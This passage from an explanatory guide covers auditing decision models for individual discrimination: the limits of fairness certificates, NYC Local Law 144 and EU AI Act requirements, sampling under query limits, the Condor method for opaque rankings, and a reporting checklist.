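The 0.05 tolerance does not match the definition of a discriminatory instance, since a smaller difference can still change the decision and a larger one may not. A certificate should therefore state which property it proves. The proof also covers only the mathematical version of the model and the range of inputs given to the solver, so rounding in the deployed program could still change a decision close to the threshold.

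Akash and colleagues say they certified two Bank networks, but their results table contradicts this. Fairify found instances in both, including people in one network with about five distinct outputs, which is impossible if all outputs are within 0.05 of each other. The reason may be that HyFair's solver was limited to 100 seconds per run. If it ran out of time before completing the proof, the search failed and the network was not certified. Before accepting any such claim, an auditor should ask whether the solver finished.

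Certification is most useful for small networks and tree ensembles. For other models, the best available evidence is usually an upper bound on the rate of discriminatory inputs, estimated by random sampling, together with searches by several different generators that found no discriminatory cases.

### What the law asks for

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of candidates selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest share. The law doesn't set a minimum for the resulting ratios.

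If the toy model chose job candidates, its selection rates of 43% and 53% would give a ratio of 0.81. In the version with opposite biases, the ratio would be 1.0 even though 20% of profiles are discriminatory. The law doesn't require individual tests, so an employer could comply without discovering any of these cases. But the law's audit can reveal unequal selection rates in a tool that passes every individual test because it doesn't take sex as an input.

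The law remains relevant in late 2026. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive now that it has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

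The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and judging creditworthiness. Providers must manage risks, examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act doesn't prescribe flip tests or a particular measure of group fairness. Discriminatory instances could support a provider's risk assessment, but finding none would not by itself show that the provider had met these duties.

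Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, an amendment delayed the rules for hiring and credit systems until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery until 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly postponed the rules and that its other changes are largely cosmetic.

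The required tests could still become more specific. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows the EU's official technical standards, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was complete. A later standard on bias could call for individual tests, so providers preparing for 2027 should check new standards as they appear.

### When access is limited

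A limit on queries restricts how precisely a tester can estimate the prevalence of discrimination. With 1,000 queries, a tester can check 500 random applicants for sex discrimination. At a prevalence of 10%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If the sample contains no discriminatory instances, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.6%. If the attribute is age, with nine bands, the same limit may cover only 111 applicants, which raises the margin to 5.6 points and the upper bound to 2.7%. Any discriminatory instances in the sample can also serve as seeds, so sampling first wastes few queries even if the main goal is to find more instances.

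Label-only access, where the service returns classes but no probabilities, doesn't affect the estimate, because the flip test needs only classes. It mainly weakens the search, which then has to start from confirmed instances. If the sample contains none, the auditor should report that the search had little to guide it.

An online service can also change during the audit or give different answers to the same query. The tester should record the date of every query and repeat both queries for each reported pair. If either decision changes, the pair isn't proof of discrimination.

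An auditor who can't query a system might receive only a list of job candidates, their features and the order in which the system ranked them. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) presents Condor, a method for this case. Condor takes the ranking and the protected attribute and removes from each the part that relevant features, such as experience, can predict. It then measures how strongly the two remainders are associated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

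To test whether this score could be due to chance, Condor keeps the features and the ranking fixed and generates new values of the protected attribute from a model of how it depends on the features. Ferrara and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the repetitions score at least as high as the real data, they conclude that the ranking depends on the protected attribute even after accounting for the relevant features. A second test ignores those features. If only the second test finds an association, the protected attribute influences the ranking through the relevant features. If neither test finds one, the ranking passes the audit.

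This method can't produce a discriminatory instance, because the auditor can't change a candidate's sex and run the system again. It also depends on having the features the system used. If the system used a test score that the auditor never received, and men and women scored differently on it, the score's influence could look like direct discrimination by sex. A significant result is a good reason to ask for query access, which would let the auditor run the flip test.

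### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret an audit or repeat it.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the tester could see classes, probabilities or the model's internals, with the model's version and the dates of the test |
| Population | Whom the estimated rate describes, and how the tester drew the sample |
| Protected values | Every value tried, any attributes changed together, and any dependent features changed with them |
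| Budget | The running time, the stopping rule and the total number of queries, including those for explanations and estimated gradients |
| Seeds | How many there were, where they came from, how the tester chose them and how many were already discriminatory |
| Duplicates | The number of distinct instances, the rule for grouping near-duplicates and the number of patterns left after grouping |
| Plausibility checks | Which checks the tester used and how many instances passed each one |
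| Random baseline | The number of random draws and hits, with the 95% interval or upper bound, beside the search's success rate |
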